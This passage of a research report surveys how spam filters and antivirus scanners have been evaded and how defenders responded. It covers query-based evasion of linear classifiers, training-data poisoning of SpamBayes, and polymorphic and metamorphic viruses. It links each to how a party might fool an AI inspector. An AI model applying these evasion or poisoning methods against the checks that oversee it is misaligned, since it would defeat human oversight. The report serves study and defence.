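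The filter's reply is to work backwards. For each message x′ that arrives, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have sent in that form:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would turn into x′.

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. When the seven-word message arrives, the filter assigns it a higher probability of being spam than it would from the words alone, because a spammer would have gained by turning the four-word message into this one.

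Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. These are the results with a false positive penalty of 10.

| Filter | What the spammer does | Spam missed, of 481 | Legitimate mail flagged, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary naive Bayes | Nothing | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary naive Bayes | Adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Anticipates the spammer | Adds words | 93 | 0 |
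| Ordinary naive Bayes | Swaps in synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Anticipates the spammer | Swaps in synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Adding words defeated the ordinary filter completely, and the reply recovered all of the loss. Against synonyms it recovered most of it.

These results assume that each side knows the other's gains and costs, and that the spammer knows every weight in the original filter. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, although they think each side could make a rough guess. They also assume that the spammer doesn't know about the filter's response. Lowd and Meek call these assumptions unrealistic. The experiment also tested the new filter only against the exact spammer it was designed for.

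The equations suggest that other spammers would do better. If a spammer adds a few more words than necessary, the message is not the smallest disguise that would work for any spam, so the filter falls back on its ordinary estimate and allows it. A spammer who changes nothing may get through too. The filter assumes that a rational spammer would have disguised any message that a small disguise could save, so it ignores the possibility that such a message is undisguised spam. This helps explain why false positives fell, but the assumption is dangerous for real spammers, many of whom kept using old techniques for years, as Guerra and colleagues found with SpamAssassin. A designer could run the ordinary filter alongside the new one, but its false positives would return.

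Dalvi and colleagues also had the spammer and the filter take turns adapting to each other for many rounds. The filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Once the filter learned that the spammer's good words appeared in spam, the spammer switched to others, and the first set then became useful again.

The designer of an AI inspector would probably struggle to guess how much effort a party would need to hide a breach, even though that party knows the inspector's program.

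### Learning a filter from its verdicts

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, drop the assumption that the evader already knows the filter. Their evader can submit any item and see whether the detector flags it. A spammer can do this with an account behind the filter, and malware authors could later do it by paying a testing service. The evader starts with one flagged item and one allowed item, and knows which features the detector uses and how undesirable each change to an item would be to the evader.

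The evader succeeds by finding the lowest-cost item that the detector allows, or one whose cost is within a fixed factor of the lowest, and doesn't need to reconstruct the whole detector. The number of queries must be polynomial in the number of features and in the size of the detector and the two starting items. For example, it may grow like the square or cube of the number of features, but must not double with every feature added.

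Some detectors resist this. Suppose a detector allows only two of all possible items, and the evader starts with the one less useful to it. The detector's verdicts give no clue to the other, so the evader can find it only by luck or exhaustive search. An evader can learn much more from the verdicts of a linear detector, which adds up a weight for each feature and compares the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters are both linear when the odds are written as logarithms.

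Lowd and Meek first consider features that can vary smoothly. The evader changes the flagged item into the allowed one, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips, which takes at most one query per feature. The evader then adjusts the last feature changed in smaller and smaller steps to get an item almost exactly on the threshold, and moves each of the other features in turn until the verdict flips again. The smaller the move needed, the larger the feature's weight. Each search takes few queries because each query halves the remaining range. Finally, the evader changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

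A word is either present or absent, so the evader cannot search by halving. Lowd and Meek prove that even finding out whether a particular word matters can be intractable, but the evader doesn't need to know. Starting from a message the filter allows, the evader undoes its differences from the ideal sales pitch one by one, also tries replacing two differences with one new one, and keeps every step that the filter still allows. When no step works, the message has at most twice the minimum number of differences. If a message with fewer than half as many differences could get through, at least one of them would have to lower the spam score more than the two weakest differences in the current message combined, and the evader would already have made that swap.

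In tests on the two Hotmail filters, the method usually did better than this guarantee. With a 23,000-word dictionary, the median run took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. More than half of the runs came within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and none ended more than 50% above it. With a 1,000-word list, the medians fell to about 25,000 and 10,000. In 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum entropy runs, the evader never found a word that flipped the verdict and would have had to start again from a different pair of messages.

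Lowd and Meek leave open whether this search works on a filter that changes partway through. If a filter is retrained every day, the evader has to finish all the queries within a day or rely on out-of-date answers. A party with its own copy of an AI inspector could keep querying the same model until that model was replaced. However, the proof covers only linear detectors, so it doesn't apply to language models.

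### Games in which the filter moves first

In practice, a designer releases a filter and spammers then respond to it. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees that move before replying. The designer anticipates the sender's reply and chooses the filter weights, w, that will do best after it. The sender then shifts each message in the direction that lowers its score, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance.

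In the solution, the sender's reply changes a message's score by τ‖w‖², where τ depends on the sender's gains and costs and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Large weights therefore make evasion easier. This fits Lowd and Meek's finding that the maximum entropy filter, which had a few very large weights, was easier to beat by sending it test messages.

Other models have both sides move at once and look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2011), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, give the conditions for relying on one. Both sides must move without seeing the other's choice, know each other's costs and act rationally, and there must be only one equilibrium. If there are two and each side picks a different one, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad for both. Brückner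 and Scheffer published a proof of the last condition in 2009, but Kanzow found a flaw in it the next year. The Stackelberg model does not need a single equilibrium or a sender who moves without seeing the designer's choice, but it does need a sender who minimises the costs the designer has specified.

Brückner and colleagues tested this kind of protection on mail from an email provider. An ordinary filter had an F1 score of 0.957 when the sender did not adapt and 0.912 when a simulated sender played the equilibrium. The equilibrium filter scored 0.924 and 0.925 in the same two cases, so it was about three points worse than the ordinary filter if the sender did not adapt and about one point better if the sender did. The tradeoff was better on a collection of mailing-list messages, where the equilibrium filter was 0.3 points worse without adaptation and 1.8 points better with it.

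Brückner and Scheffer also ran frozen tests, in which a detector gets no updates and is tested on items that appeared later. They trained each filter on 400 old messages and tested it on later mail from four collections, the longest covering seven years. Their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than the ordinary filter in 57 of 80 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. Against a Nash filter it won 16 and lost 14, so modelling who moves first made little difference. The game-based filters' advantage over ordinary ones shrank with more training mail. The results also don't show that spammers behaved as the model assumes, because a filter that avoids large weights may cope better with any kind of drift.

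How much a sender loses by changing a message proved hard to measure. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it from mail slightly newer than the training data, but changing the value barely affected results on that mail, though it mattered much more on later mail. They eventually used a fixed value that had generally worked well.

Simulations by Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, suggest that the evader's gain depends heavily on that cost. In their model the evader moves first and loses some profit for each unit of disguise. The evader's average gain, out of a possible 1, rose from 0.19 to 0.50 when disguise was free, but only to 0.20 when it had a modest cost. The researchers advise designers to prefer features that are expensive to change, such as the network address a message comes from, over wording. Some of the SpamAssassin tests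 that lasted longest relied on such features.

An equilibrium can be bad for the filter. When the evader in these simulations could disguise messages without penalty and a false positive was penalized ten times as heavily as a miss, the evader got 98% of the maximum gain, and the filter did best by letting almost everything through. The equilibrium also lasts only as long as the costs stay the same. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham wrote that spammers' software could insert random words or misspell suspicious ones, but that it would take AI to rewrite a message in less spammy language. Language models can now do this very cheaply, so anyone who built a filter around the costs spammers faced in 2004 would badly underestimate how much spammers can change their messages.

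## Gmail and other large providers: constant retraining and checks on the sender

Google can change Gmail's filter at any time, and nobody outside the company can read the model. Spammers can still open an account and send themselves test messages, as they did with AOL, but the filter may change before they finish a search like Lowd and Meek's.

A large provider also sees far more mail than a filter on one company's server. If thousands of people receive the same message and a few report it, the provider can block the remaining copies. A change takes effect for everyone once the provider installs it on its own servers, whereas SpamAssassin's corrected date rule helped only the servers that fetched it. The provider can remove malicious messages even after delivery, which Microsoft (2026) describes as a backstop.

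Central control also lets one fault affect many people. On 24 January 2026, Gmail's spam checks failed for many messages over about five hours. According to Google (2026), affected users saw warning banners, and some mail arrived about ten minutes late.

### From a user's report to a new model

Kumaran, who manages Gmail's security products at Google, writes in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* that the filters learn from users, both when someone marks a message as spam and when someone signals that they want a sender's mail.

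The provider then has to turn these reports into reliable labels. It can't assume every report is correct, because people sometimes report newsletters they signed up for and forgot. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) describes a language model that Google trained on phishing, malware and spam, which reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before. This could remove much of the labelling bottleneck, although Wen doesn't say how accurate the model's reviews are.

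Next, engineers train candidate models on the new labels. *Spam does not bring us joy* (Kumaran, 2019) describes training several in parallel, monitoring the training, and estimating how useful each model will be. Engineers add the best candidate to the older models and hand-written rules on Google's servers. Users report its mistakes, and those reports supply labels for the next round.

All of this depends on somebody noticing the spam, so it should work best against large campaigns. Kumaran says that messages from new domains that hid a little spam in legitimate traffic used to be very hard to detect. An AI inspector would be worse off, because a breach it missed might have no recipient to report it.

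### What Google has published about its error rates

Google's best-known figure has barely changed in a decade. The table's numbers for 2012 and 2015 come from VentureBeat's *Gmail is now blocking 100 million more spam emails a day*, for 2019 from Kumaran, for 2023 from Kumaran's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (2023), and for 2024 from Wen.

| Year | Share of spam, phishing and malware blocked | Other figures |
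|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 99% (spam only) | – |
| 2015 | 99.9% | Under 0.05% of legitimate mail sent to spam folders |
| 2019 | More than 99.9% | New models block about 100 million more spam messages a day |
| 2023 | More than 99.9% | Nearly 15 billion unwanted messages blocked a day |
| 2024 | More than 99.9% | New language model blocks 20% more spam; users report 35% fewer scams than a year earlier |

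Google's figures are hard to reconcile. VentureBeat reports that before 2019 Google had said it stopped 10 million unwanted messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day. If that was 99.9% of the total, about 14 million a day were getting through, yet the new models of 2019 caught another 100 million a day. Perhaps Google can count a message as spam only if the filter or a user identifies it. The true share of missed spam would then be higher than 0.1%, by an unknown amount.

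Neither Kumaran nor Wen gives the update interval or the response time. The only false positive rate in the table is from 2015. On 18 December 2024, about a month after that year's holiday surge began, Wen wrote that Google typically sees a second wave of attacks around then, as attackers adjust and try new things. This is the closest thing to a measurement of speed. It might mean attackers need about a month to adapt, but the shopping season could produce a second wave by itself.

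SE Labs (2022), a testing company, sent targeted attacks through several email services. Google Workspace Enterprise, which includes the business version of Gmail, was good at letting legitimate messages through but detected fewer than half of the threats. That is much worse than Google's 99.9%, but both results can be true because mass spam probably makes up nearly all of the mail behind Google's figure. A party trying to deceive an AI inspector would be more like SE Labs's attackers than like a mass spammer.

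### Refreshing spam, legitimate mail or both

A provider may find it easier to get fresh examples of one kind of mail than the other. Spam traps, for example, supply only spam. Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, tested whether refreshing only one kind is enough. They used mail from two people, about 160,000 messages over eight months for one and 207,000 over eleven months for the other. Their filter was a logistic regression model, much like Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter. They always tested it on the latest month and trained it on a single earlier month, which they moved progressively further back. They measured error as the chance that the filter ranks a random legitimate message as more spam-like than a random spam message.

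In the first results from the smaller mailbox, training on new spam and old legitimate mail worked worse than training on old mail of both kinds. The filter had learned to recognise new messages instead of spam, so it flagged large amounts of new legitimate mail. Deleting the dates from the headers made no measurable difference, because the filter could still date a message from its daylight saving offset, the name and software version of a mail server, or an ID number generated from the clock. Martins da Cruz and Cormack found these clues by training the filter to separate old mail from new, and then wrote scripts to delete them.

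With the clues gone, a filter trained on new legitimate mail and old spam did nearly as well in the smaller mailbox as one trained on new mail of both kinds. In the larger mailbox, updating only one kind of mail let errors on the other kind grow, and for much of the period the filter trained on new legitimate mail and old spam did worse than one trained on old mail of both kinds. When the researchers added new messages without discarding old ones, updating both kinds worked best overall, updating one came next, and updating neither was worst.

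The filter lost little accuracy when it was not retrained on newer mail. As the training mail for the larger mailbox aged by about ten months, the error rose from roughly 0.015% to 0.025%. The uncertainty range ran from 0.005% to 0.05%, so there may have been no real rise. Martins da Cruz and Cormack conclude that a filter does not always need recent mail. But spammers had never faced this experimental filter, so the result shows how much mail changed in general and is weak evidence of how quickly spammers would have learned to evade it.

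### Corrupting the training mail

A filter that learns from incoming mail also learns from an attacker's messages. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues exploited this in SpamBayes, one of the filters that Wittel and Wu had tested, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). Their attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, which the victim correctly labels as spam. At the next retraining, the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and starts to flag legitimate mail. The victim then has to search the spam folder for real messages or switch the filter off, and both expose the victim to the spam.

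The researchers started with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. About 100 attack messages, or 1% of the training mail, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Each contained the 90,000 most common words from a collection of Usenet discussion groups. When attack messages made up 2% of the mail, they held more than six times as many words as all the original messages together, so a limit on message length would stop this version of the attack.

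A second version, the focused attack, needs far fewer words. For example, a contractor could try to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid by sending the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and employees, so that the filter learns to associate them with spam. In a test with a mailbox of 5,000 messages, the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the words in the target message. This changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets.

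Nelson and colleagues tried two defences:

- **Reject On Negative Impact** trains a small filter with and without each new message, and discards the message if it causes too many errors on other mail. In a small test, it caught every message stuffed with dictionary words and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against the focused attack, which does no visible harm until the rival's bid arrives.
- **Dynamic thresholds** rely on the fact that the attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail alike. The filter sets its thresholds again using half of the training mail. It then never labelled legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

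One per cent of Gmail's training mail is presumably a huge number of messages. However, Kumaran writes that Gmail also adapts its protection to each user, so an attack on one person's mail might need far fewer. Nelson and colleagues also assumed that the victim labels every attack message as spam. Spammers with accounts at a provider could mark their own messages as wanted, and the researchers expected such labels to allow stronger attacks that put spam in the inbox.

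The risk would be greater for an AI inspector that learned from past appeals, because with only two parties to an agreement, each might supply half of the examples.

### One change against many misspellings

Spammers can misspell "viagra" in thousands of ways, and a filter that treats each spelling as a separate word has to learn them one by one. In 2023 Google announced that it had replaced the part of Gmail's spam classifier that turns text into numbers. The new part, RETVec (Resilient & Efficient Text Vectorizer), works from the characters in each word. Google trained it on altered text so that a damaged spelling gets nearly the same numbers as the original. The classifier can then treat "v.ia.g.ra" much like "viagra", even if no spammer has used that misspelling before. This also helps with invisible characters and homoglyphs (characters that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic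 "a").

Google reported that the change improved spam detection by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4%, and cut the model's use of Google's machine-learning chips by 83%. The model's scores probably became better at separating spam from legitimate mail, because moving the threshold alone could not have improved both error rates.

But a filter that already blocks 99.9% of spam can't block 38% more of it. The figure must refer to something narrower, perhaps the text classifier's results on difficult messages, but Google doesn't say what. The figure also compares the new system with the old one without showing how long the gain lasted. Spammers who could no longer hide words by misspelling them could still use different words or put their text in a picture.

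### Features that cost spammers more to change

Martins da Cruz and Cormack found that headers alone identified spam almost as well as whole messages did, while body text alone was much less reliable. They suggest that spammers kept rewriting their messages but sending them through the same kinds of botnet. Among SpamAssassin's tests, those that checked the sending computer had also often lasted longest.

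Large providers therefore track each sender's reputation. They look at the history of the network address and domain a message comes from, including how recipients reacted to earlier mail. A new domain has no history, and a spammer who builds a good reputation may lose it after one campaign.

Reputation is of little use if anyone can forge a sender's name, as email originally allowed. Three standards now make forgery harder. SPF lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks against a key published by the domain. DMARC ties these checks to the address the reader sees and lets the owner ask other servers to reject mail that fails.

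In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication for all mail sent to Gmail. Kumaran reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching users then fell by 75%. In February 2024 Google added rules for bulk senders, those who send more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. They must meet a higher authentication standard, let people unsubscribe with one click, and act on each request within two days. They must also keep their spam rate below 0.3%, according to HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*. A sender whose 5,000 messages all reach inboxes would hit that limit with 15 complaints.

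Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* describes enforcement as "gradual and progressive". Google first returned temporary errors for a small share of the messages that broke the rules, then began rejecting such mail in April 2024. TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users* dates a stricter phase, with permanent rejection, to about November 2025, two years after Google announced the rules. Enforcement presumably took this long because so many legitimate senders had to change their systems. Google can replace a model much faster because nobody else has to change anything.

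Valimail, which sells authentication services, reports Google's figures for the effect of the 2024 rules in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer in 2024. These figures don't measure spam, because the number of unauthenticated messages falls whenever a sender starts signing its mail correctly, whether that sender is a newsletter or a spammer who has registered a domain.

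Some attackers now send phishing emails through reputable companies' services so that the messages look trustworthy to filters. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes a phishing message placed inside a notification from Jira, a project-tracking service, with a valid signature from Jira's owner, Atlassian. Another message came from a probably hijacked business account at Microsoft and passed all three authentication checks. Its short, ordinary text asked the reader to process a purchase order, and the link to the phishing page was inside an attached Word document. Both methods take more work than rewriting a subject line, and Atlassian or Microsoft can close the account.

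Spammers may find their banks even harder to replace. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) followed the links in three months of spam to the shops behind them and placed test orders to see which banks processed the payments. A handful of banks did so for 95% of the medicines, imitation luxury goods and software that the spam advertised. A spammer can register a new domain in minutes, but opening an account with another bank costs more and takes much longer. The researchers suggested that card issuers could refuse certain payments to those banks. This would do little against phishing or fake invoices, since those scams don't need a shop that accepts cards.

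### AI-written spam and the filter tests of 2026

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated how much spam language models write. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) covers their analysis of unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. The researchers could not know for certain which emails a model had written, so they assumed that people had written nearly everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Any earlier email that an AI-text detector flagged was therefore probably a false positive, and the researchers used the resulting error rate to calibrate their detectors.

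The researchers used the most precise of three detectors and estimated that AI had written at least 51% of the spam by April 2025. The share was 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal typically asks a senior employee to transfer money. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes, but they sounded about as urgent as those written by people. Some were reworded versions of the same message, and Barracuda suggests that attackers were testing which wording worked best. RETVec would do little against such messages because they contain no damaged words to repair.

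Wei Hao, the study's lead author, says that better writing makes spam harder to detect (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). That is plausible, but the study can't show it because it covered only emails that Barracuda had detected. AI may have written a larger or smaller share of the spam that got through. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so the share may differ elsewhere. The calibration also becomes less certain over time, since people's own writing may have changed after 2022.

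Researchers at Teesside University tested whether 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4 would get past providers' filters. Gmail let through 86% of them and Outlook 96%, while Yahoo blocked 90%. The sample is small, and so few messages probably give a provider no user reports to learn from, so the results better indicate how these filters handle a new, small attack than a large campaign.

Filters did far better on mass spam in May 2026, when Răileanu and Luca sent 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones through each product as the mail arrived.

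| Product | Spam caught | Phishing caught | Legitimate messages flagged, of 1,177 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine commercial products | 99.4% to 99.99% | 99.5% to 99.99% | 0 |
| Rspamd Premium | 93.0% | 94.1% | 2 |
| Rspamd, open source | 68.0% | 54.8% | 39 |

Well-maintained filters catch nearly all bulk spam, even though AI may still write about half of all spam. The open-source filter did much worse, but the test doesn't show how much of the difference comes from fresher data, better models or how the testers set it up.

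The sample of legitimate mail is also small. A filter that wrongly flags one message in 400 would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 1,177 messages. Half of the products took part privately, with unpublished results, so the public ones may be better than average. In the same weeks, Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026) began a separate test of add-on filters for Microsoft 365, with Microsoft's basic filter as the baseline. The main test did not include Gmail.

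## Polymorphic and metamorphic viruses: when each copy looks different

Spam has to make sense to a reader, which limits how far a spammer can disguise it. A computer virus only has to run, so its writer can change every byte of a copy as long as the program still does the same thing. From 1990 onwards, some viruses made such changes automatically each time they spread, so antivirus companies had to look for something that stayed the same in every copy.

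### Fixed patterns and encrypted viruses

A virus is a program that copies itself into other programs, and the first viruses made identical copies. According to Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, antivirus researchers looked for a sequence of bytes that appeared in every copy of a virus and in no other program. They added this signature to a scanner, which searched every program on the disk for it, so one signature was enough to catch every copy of the virus.

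Searching whole programs for hundreds of signatures was slow on the computers of the time. Most viruses were smaller than 4 KB and sat at the beginning or end of a program, so some scanners read only those parts. Others followed a program's first instructions and searched only where they led. These shortcuts relied on virus writers' habits. *1992 Michelangelo*, part of a history by the antivirus company Dr. Solomon Software, describes the Commander Bomber virus, which could be anywhere in a file. Scanners then had to search the entire file or find a cleverer way to locate the virus.

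Cascade, which the same company's *1986-1987 The Prologue* includes among the early viruses, was one of the first to encrypt itself. An encrypted virus typically uses a different key for each copy, so its body, the main part of the virus, looks different every time. The decrypting code has to run first, so it can't be encrypted, and Cascade's was the same in every copy. Researchers therefore took their signatures from that code.

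Nachenberg writes that this code usually contained at least 10 to 15 distinctive bytes. Signatures this short were more likely to appear in harmless programs by chance, so scanners also tried to undo the encryption, which was usually simple, and looked for the virus body underneath. The sources don't record how long this response took, but scanners already searched for byte patterns and needed only new ones.

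### Polymorphic viruses and emulation

Mark Washburn's virus 1260, which Virus Bulletin dissected in March 1990, was the first polymorphic virus. It wrote different decrypting code for each copy, so neither that code nor the encrypted body had a fixed pattern. Antivirus companies responded by writing a separate detection program for each polymorphic virus, based on all the forms its decrypting code could take. Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (1996) says writing one often took days or months. According to *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, false alarms also increased, because a description broad enough to cover every form of a virus may also fit a harmless file.

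In 1991 a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger announced a virus with four billion forms. Instead, according to *1991 Product Launches and Polymorphism*, the Mutation Engine appeared in January 1992, a component that other writers could add to their own viruses to make them polymorphic. About four months later, on 11 May, the antivirus company McAfee announced that its users had nothing to fear from such viruses, in a statement reproduced in *The Engine that Kills! A Mutating Menance!* (Bishop, 1992).

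McAfee was describing its own product, and other evidence was less reassuring. *Hunting for Metamorphic* (Ször and Ferrie, 2001) reports early tests in which most scanners missed some files infected by Mutation Engine viruses, occasionally as many as 10%. If a user replaces every infected file the scanner finds with a clean backup, the missed copies keep infecting the clean files, and the scanner misses some of the new copies too. Eventually, every program on the computer could be infected without the scanner detecting any of them.

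Still, only a dozen or two viruses used the engine. It saved virus writers a great deal of work, but a scanner that could detect one of these viruses could detect the others fairly easily, so writers had little reason to adopt it.

The general solution was emulation, which several companies adopted from about 1995, five years after the 1260 virus. The scanner runs a suspect program inside an emulator, a computer simulated in software, where the program can do no damage. If the program is a polymorphic virus, its decrypting code decrypts the body. The scanner regularly searches the simulated memory for signatures while the program runs. Each polymorphic virus of the time always decrypted to the same body, so a single signature could again catch every copy of it.

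Nachenberg estimated that virus writers often needed weeks or months to create an elaborate engine, while a researcher with an emulator needed only minutes or hours to add detection for it. Nachenberg worked at Symantec, which sold antivirus software, so the estimate may favor researchers, but the difference is large enough that such a bias would hardly matter. Ször and Ferrie, also at Symantec, later estimated that the researcher's work took a few minutes to a few days. These figures exclude the time to notice a new virus and to get the update to users, so the full response took longer.

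Emulation also slows the scanning of harmless files. A scanner that emulated each program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses but would be too slow for anyone to use. One that stopped after fifteen instructions would miss viruses that begin with instructions that do nothing. Some later viruses were designed to exploit this limit. Bistro, from October 2000, could run through millions of useless steps before its real code began.

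### Metamorphic viruses

Emulation worked because a polymorphic virus has to decrypt a constant body before running it. A metamorphic virus rewrites the body itself, so there may be nothing constant to find, even in memory.

The early metamorphic viruses for 32-bit Windows changed very little from copy to copy. Regswap, from December 1998, used different registers (the processor's small storage slots) in each copy but kept the same code. A signature that allowed any value at the changing positions could still match it. Ghost, from May 2000, put its ten subroutines in a random order, which gives 10! = 3,628,800 arrangements. Signatures could still detect it, since moving a subroutine doesn't change the code inside it.

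Evol appeared two months after Ghost and was harder to detect. It replaced instructions with equivalent ones, added useless ones between them, and changed the fixed numbers in its code. Signatures based on those numbers no longer detected it after the third generation of copies. Zmist, from early 2001, took apart the program it was infecting, mixed its own code in with the program's instructions and rebuilt it. Its author published it alongside an article called "Undetectable Virus Technology".

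By that September, Ször and Ferrie were describing several ways to detect such viruses:

- **File structure.** When Zmist infects a file in its encrypted form, the file reserves at least 32 KB more memory for data than it actually contains. Compressed programs can look the same, so this check produces false positives.
- **Order of instructions.** A scanner can break the code into instructions, ignore the useless ones, and check whether the important ones appear in the expected order. Ször and Ferrie thought this made Zmist comparatively easy to detect, particularly in combination with an emulator.
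- **Requests to the operating system.** A metamorphic virus called ACG always had certain values in the registers when it made a particular request. A scanner can run the program in an emulator, stop it at each request and check for those values.

So researchers needed at most about nine months to find a way to detect Zmist, but users of some products probably waited longer. Ször and Ferrie explain that some scanners could accept new detection code as an ordinary update to their virus database. The makers of others had to change the product itself, which might take several weeks or months for all platforms. Most antivirus products still missed ACG from time to time, even though it appeared regularly in public tests.

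Simile, also called MetaPHOR, followed in 2002. Beaucamps, in *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses*, calls it the most advanced metamorphic virus of its day. *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization*, a 2003 conference paper, suggested simplifying code before scanning it, with techniques that compilers use to make programs faster. For example, a compiler removes instructions that have no effect and replaces calculations whose result never changes with that result. Simplifying two copies of a virus that look very different may make them much more alike.

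These answers did not end the problem. *Solving the metamorphic puzzle* (Fiñones and Fernandez, 2006) still describes metamorphic viruses as a challenge for the industry. But metamorphic viruses are hard to write, and malware writers can produce new-looking files with much less work by repacking, which wraps the same program in a new outer layer.

### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

Fred Cohen had shown years before Zmist that virus writers could never run out of moves. The proof in Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, defines a virus as a program that infects other programs and goes roughly as follows:

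1. Suppose there is a perfect detector, D. It can examine any program, always gives an answer, and is always right about whether the program is a virus.
2. Someone writes a program, P, that contains a copy of D and uses it to examine P itself.
3. If D labels P a virus, P stops without infecting anything. P is therefore not a virus, and D is wrong.
4. If D labels P harmless, P infects other programs. P is therefore a virus, and D is wrong again.
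5. D is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector can't exist.

Cohen used a similar argument to show that no program can always tell whether two programs are versions of the same virus. Watching behaviour can't always identify a virus either, because whether a program acts as one can depend on its input. For example, a compiler counts as a virus under Cohen's definition if it compiles a new version of itself, which it does only when given certain input.

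P defeats only the detector it was built around, and a different detector might catch it easily. Cohen accepts that for any particular virus, some detector can catch it. In *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000), David Chess and Steve White of IBM proved the stronger result that there is a single virus that no detector can catch in all its forms without also flagging some harmless program.

Like P, each copy of their virus runs a check on itself and spreads only if the check labels it harmless. Unlike P, the virus can replace this check with any other program when it spreads. So for any detector, one possible form of the virus uses that detector as its check. If the detector flags that form, the program never spreads, so the flag is a false positive. If the detector labels it harmless, the program spreads and the detector has missed a virus. Every detector therefore gets at least one form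 wrong, even if it only has to recognise this one virus.

Both proofs concern detectors that never make mistakes, but antivirus products don't have to be perfect. A scanner could flag every program that contains a copy of the scanner and uses it to check itself. This would catch Cohen's P but produce a false positive on a program that few people need. Cohen suggests accepting some false positives and some misses to catch many viruses, and warns that an attacker who knows the detector's threshold can stay below it.

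The proofs also don't show how much work evasion takes or how often it will succeed. Real virus writers have limited skill and time, and Ször and Ferrie note that bugs keep many polymorphic viruses from ever spreading among users. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) argues that the impossibility results don't make detection hopeless, and that designers should aim for methods that work well in practice.

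Spinellis proved that reliably identifying a mutating virus is NP-complete even when the virus has a maximum length. A scanner could always get the right answer eventually, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list tasks that no program can perform perfectly, including recognising when a program is unpacking hidden code and finding behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off.

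Cohen's argument also has a practical counterpart that does not require a clever program. An evader with a copy of the detector, such as a party to an agreement that uses an AI inspector, can test an item and revise it until it passes, or give up if no version does. The detector would then catch that evader only if the real check differed from the evader's own test.

### Simple changes against commercial scanners in 2004

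Antivirus products could do very well in official tests without being hard to evade. Certification laboratories required them to detect every virus on a monthly list of those in circulation and at least 90% of other known viruses. Christodorescu and Jha (2004), in *Testing Malware Detectors*, objected that such tests don't show how well a scanner recognizes disguised versions of the viruses it already detects.

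Researchers took eight viruses written in Visual Basic and checked that Norton, Sophos and McAfee scanners with up-to-date signatures detected all of them. A program then made between 31 and 5,592 variants of each virus by renaming variables, inserting useless code, rearranging the instructions without changing the order in which they ran, or encoding part of the virus as a string of digits and letters that the virus decoded when it ran.

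Renaming and adding useless code caused fewer misses than rearranging and encoding. McAfee's scanner caught almost all the renamed variants. Norton's did well on rearranged ones, but the scanners overall did badly on them. This surprised Christodorescu and Jha, because a scanner can recover the original order by following the program's jumps. They concluded that the scanners relied on the false assumption that instructions run in the order they appear in the file.

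The researchers also worked out which parts of four of the viruses each scanner used as its signature. The table lists these twelve signatures from shortest to longest. It gives each signature's length as a share of the virus and the share of disguised variants that the scanner missed.

| Scanner | Virus | Length of signature | Variants missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norton | Anna Kournikova | 3% | 12% |
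| Norton | Lucky2 | 6% | 85% |
| Norton | Yovp | 7% | 56% |
| McAfee | Yovp | 20% | 38% |
| McAfee | Lucky2 | 22% | 53% |
| McAfee | Melissa | 23% | 5% |
| Sophos | Anna Kournikova | 41% | 12% |
| McAfee | Anna Kournikova | 100% | 75% |
| Norton | Melissa | 100% | 87% |
| Sophos | Melissa | 100% | 100% |
| Sophos | Lucky2 | 100% | 100% |
| Sophos | Yovp | 100% | 100% |

In the five cases where the signature covered the whole virus, the scanners missed an average of 92% of variants, compared with 37% in the other seven. A signature that covers the whole virus will rarely match a harmless file, but almost any change to the virus stops it from matching. Short signatures could also fail. Norton's signature for Lucky2 was a single line of code, and the scanner still missed 85% of the variants.

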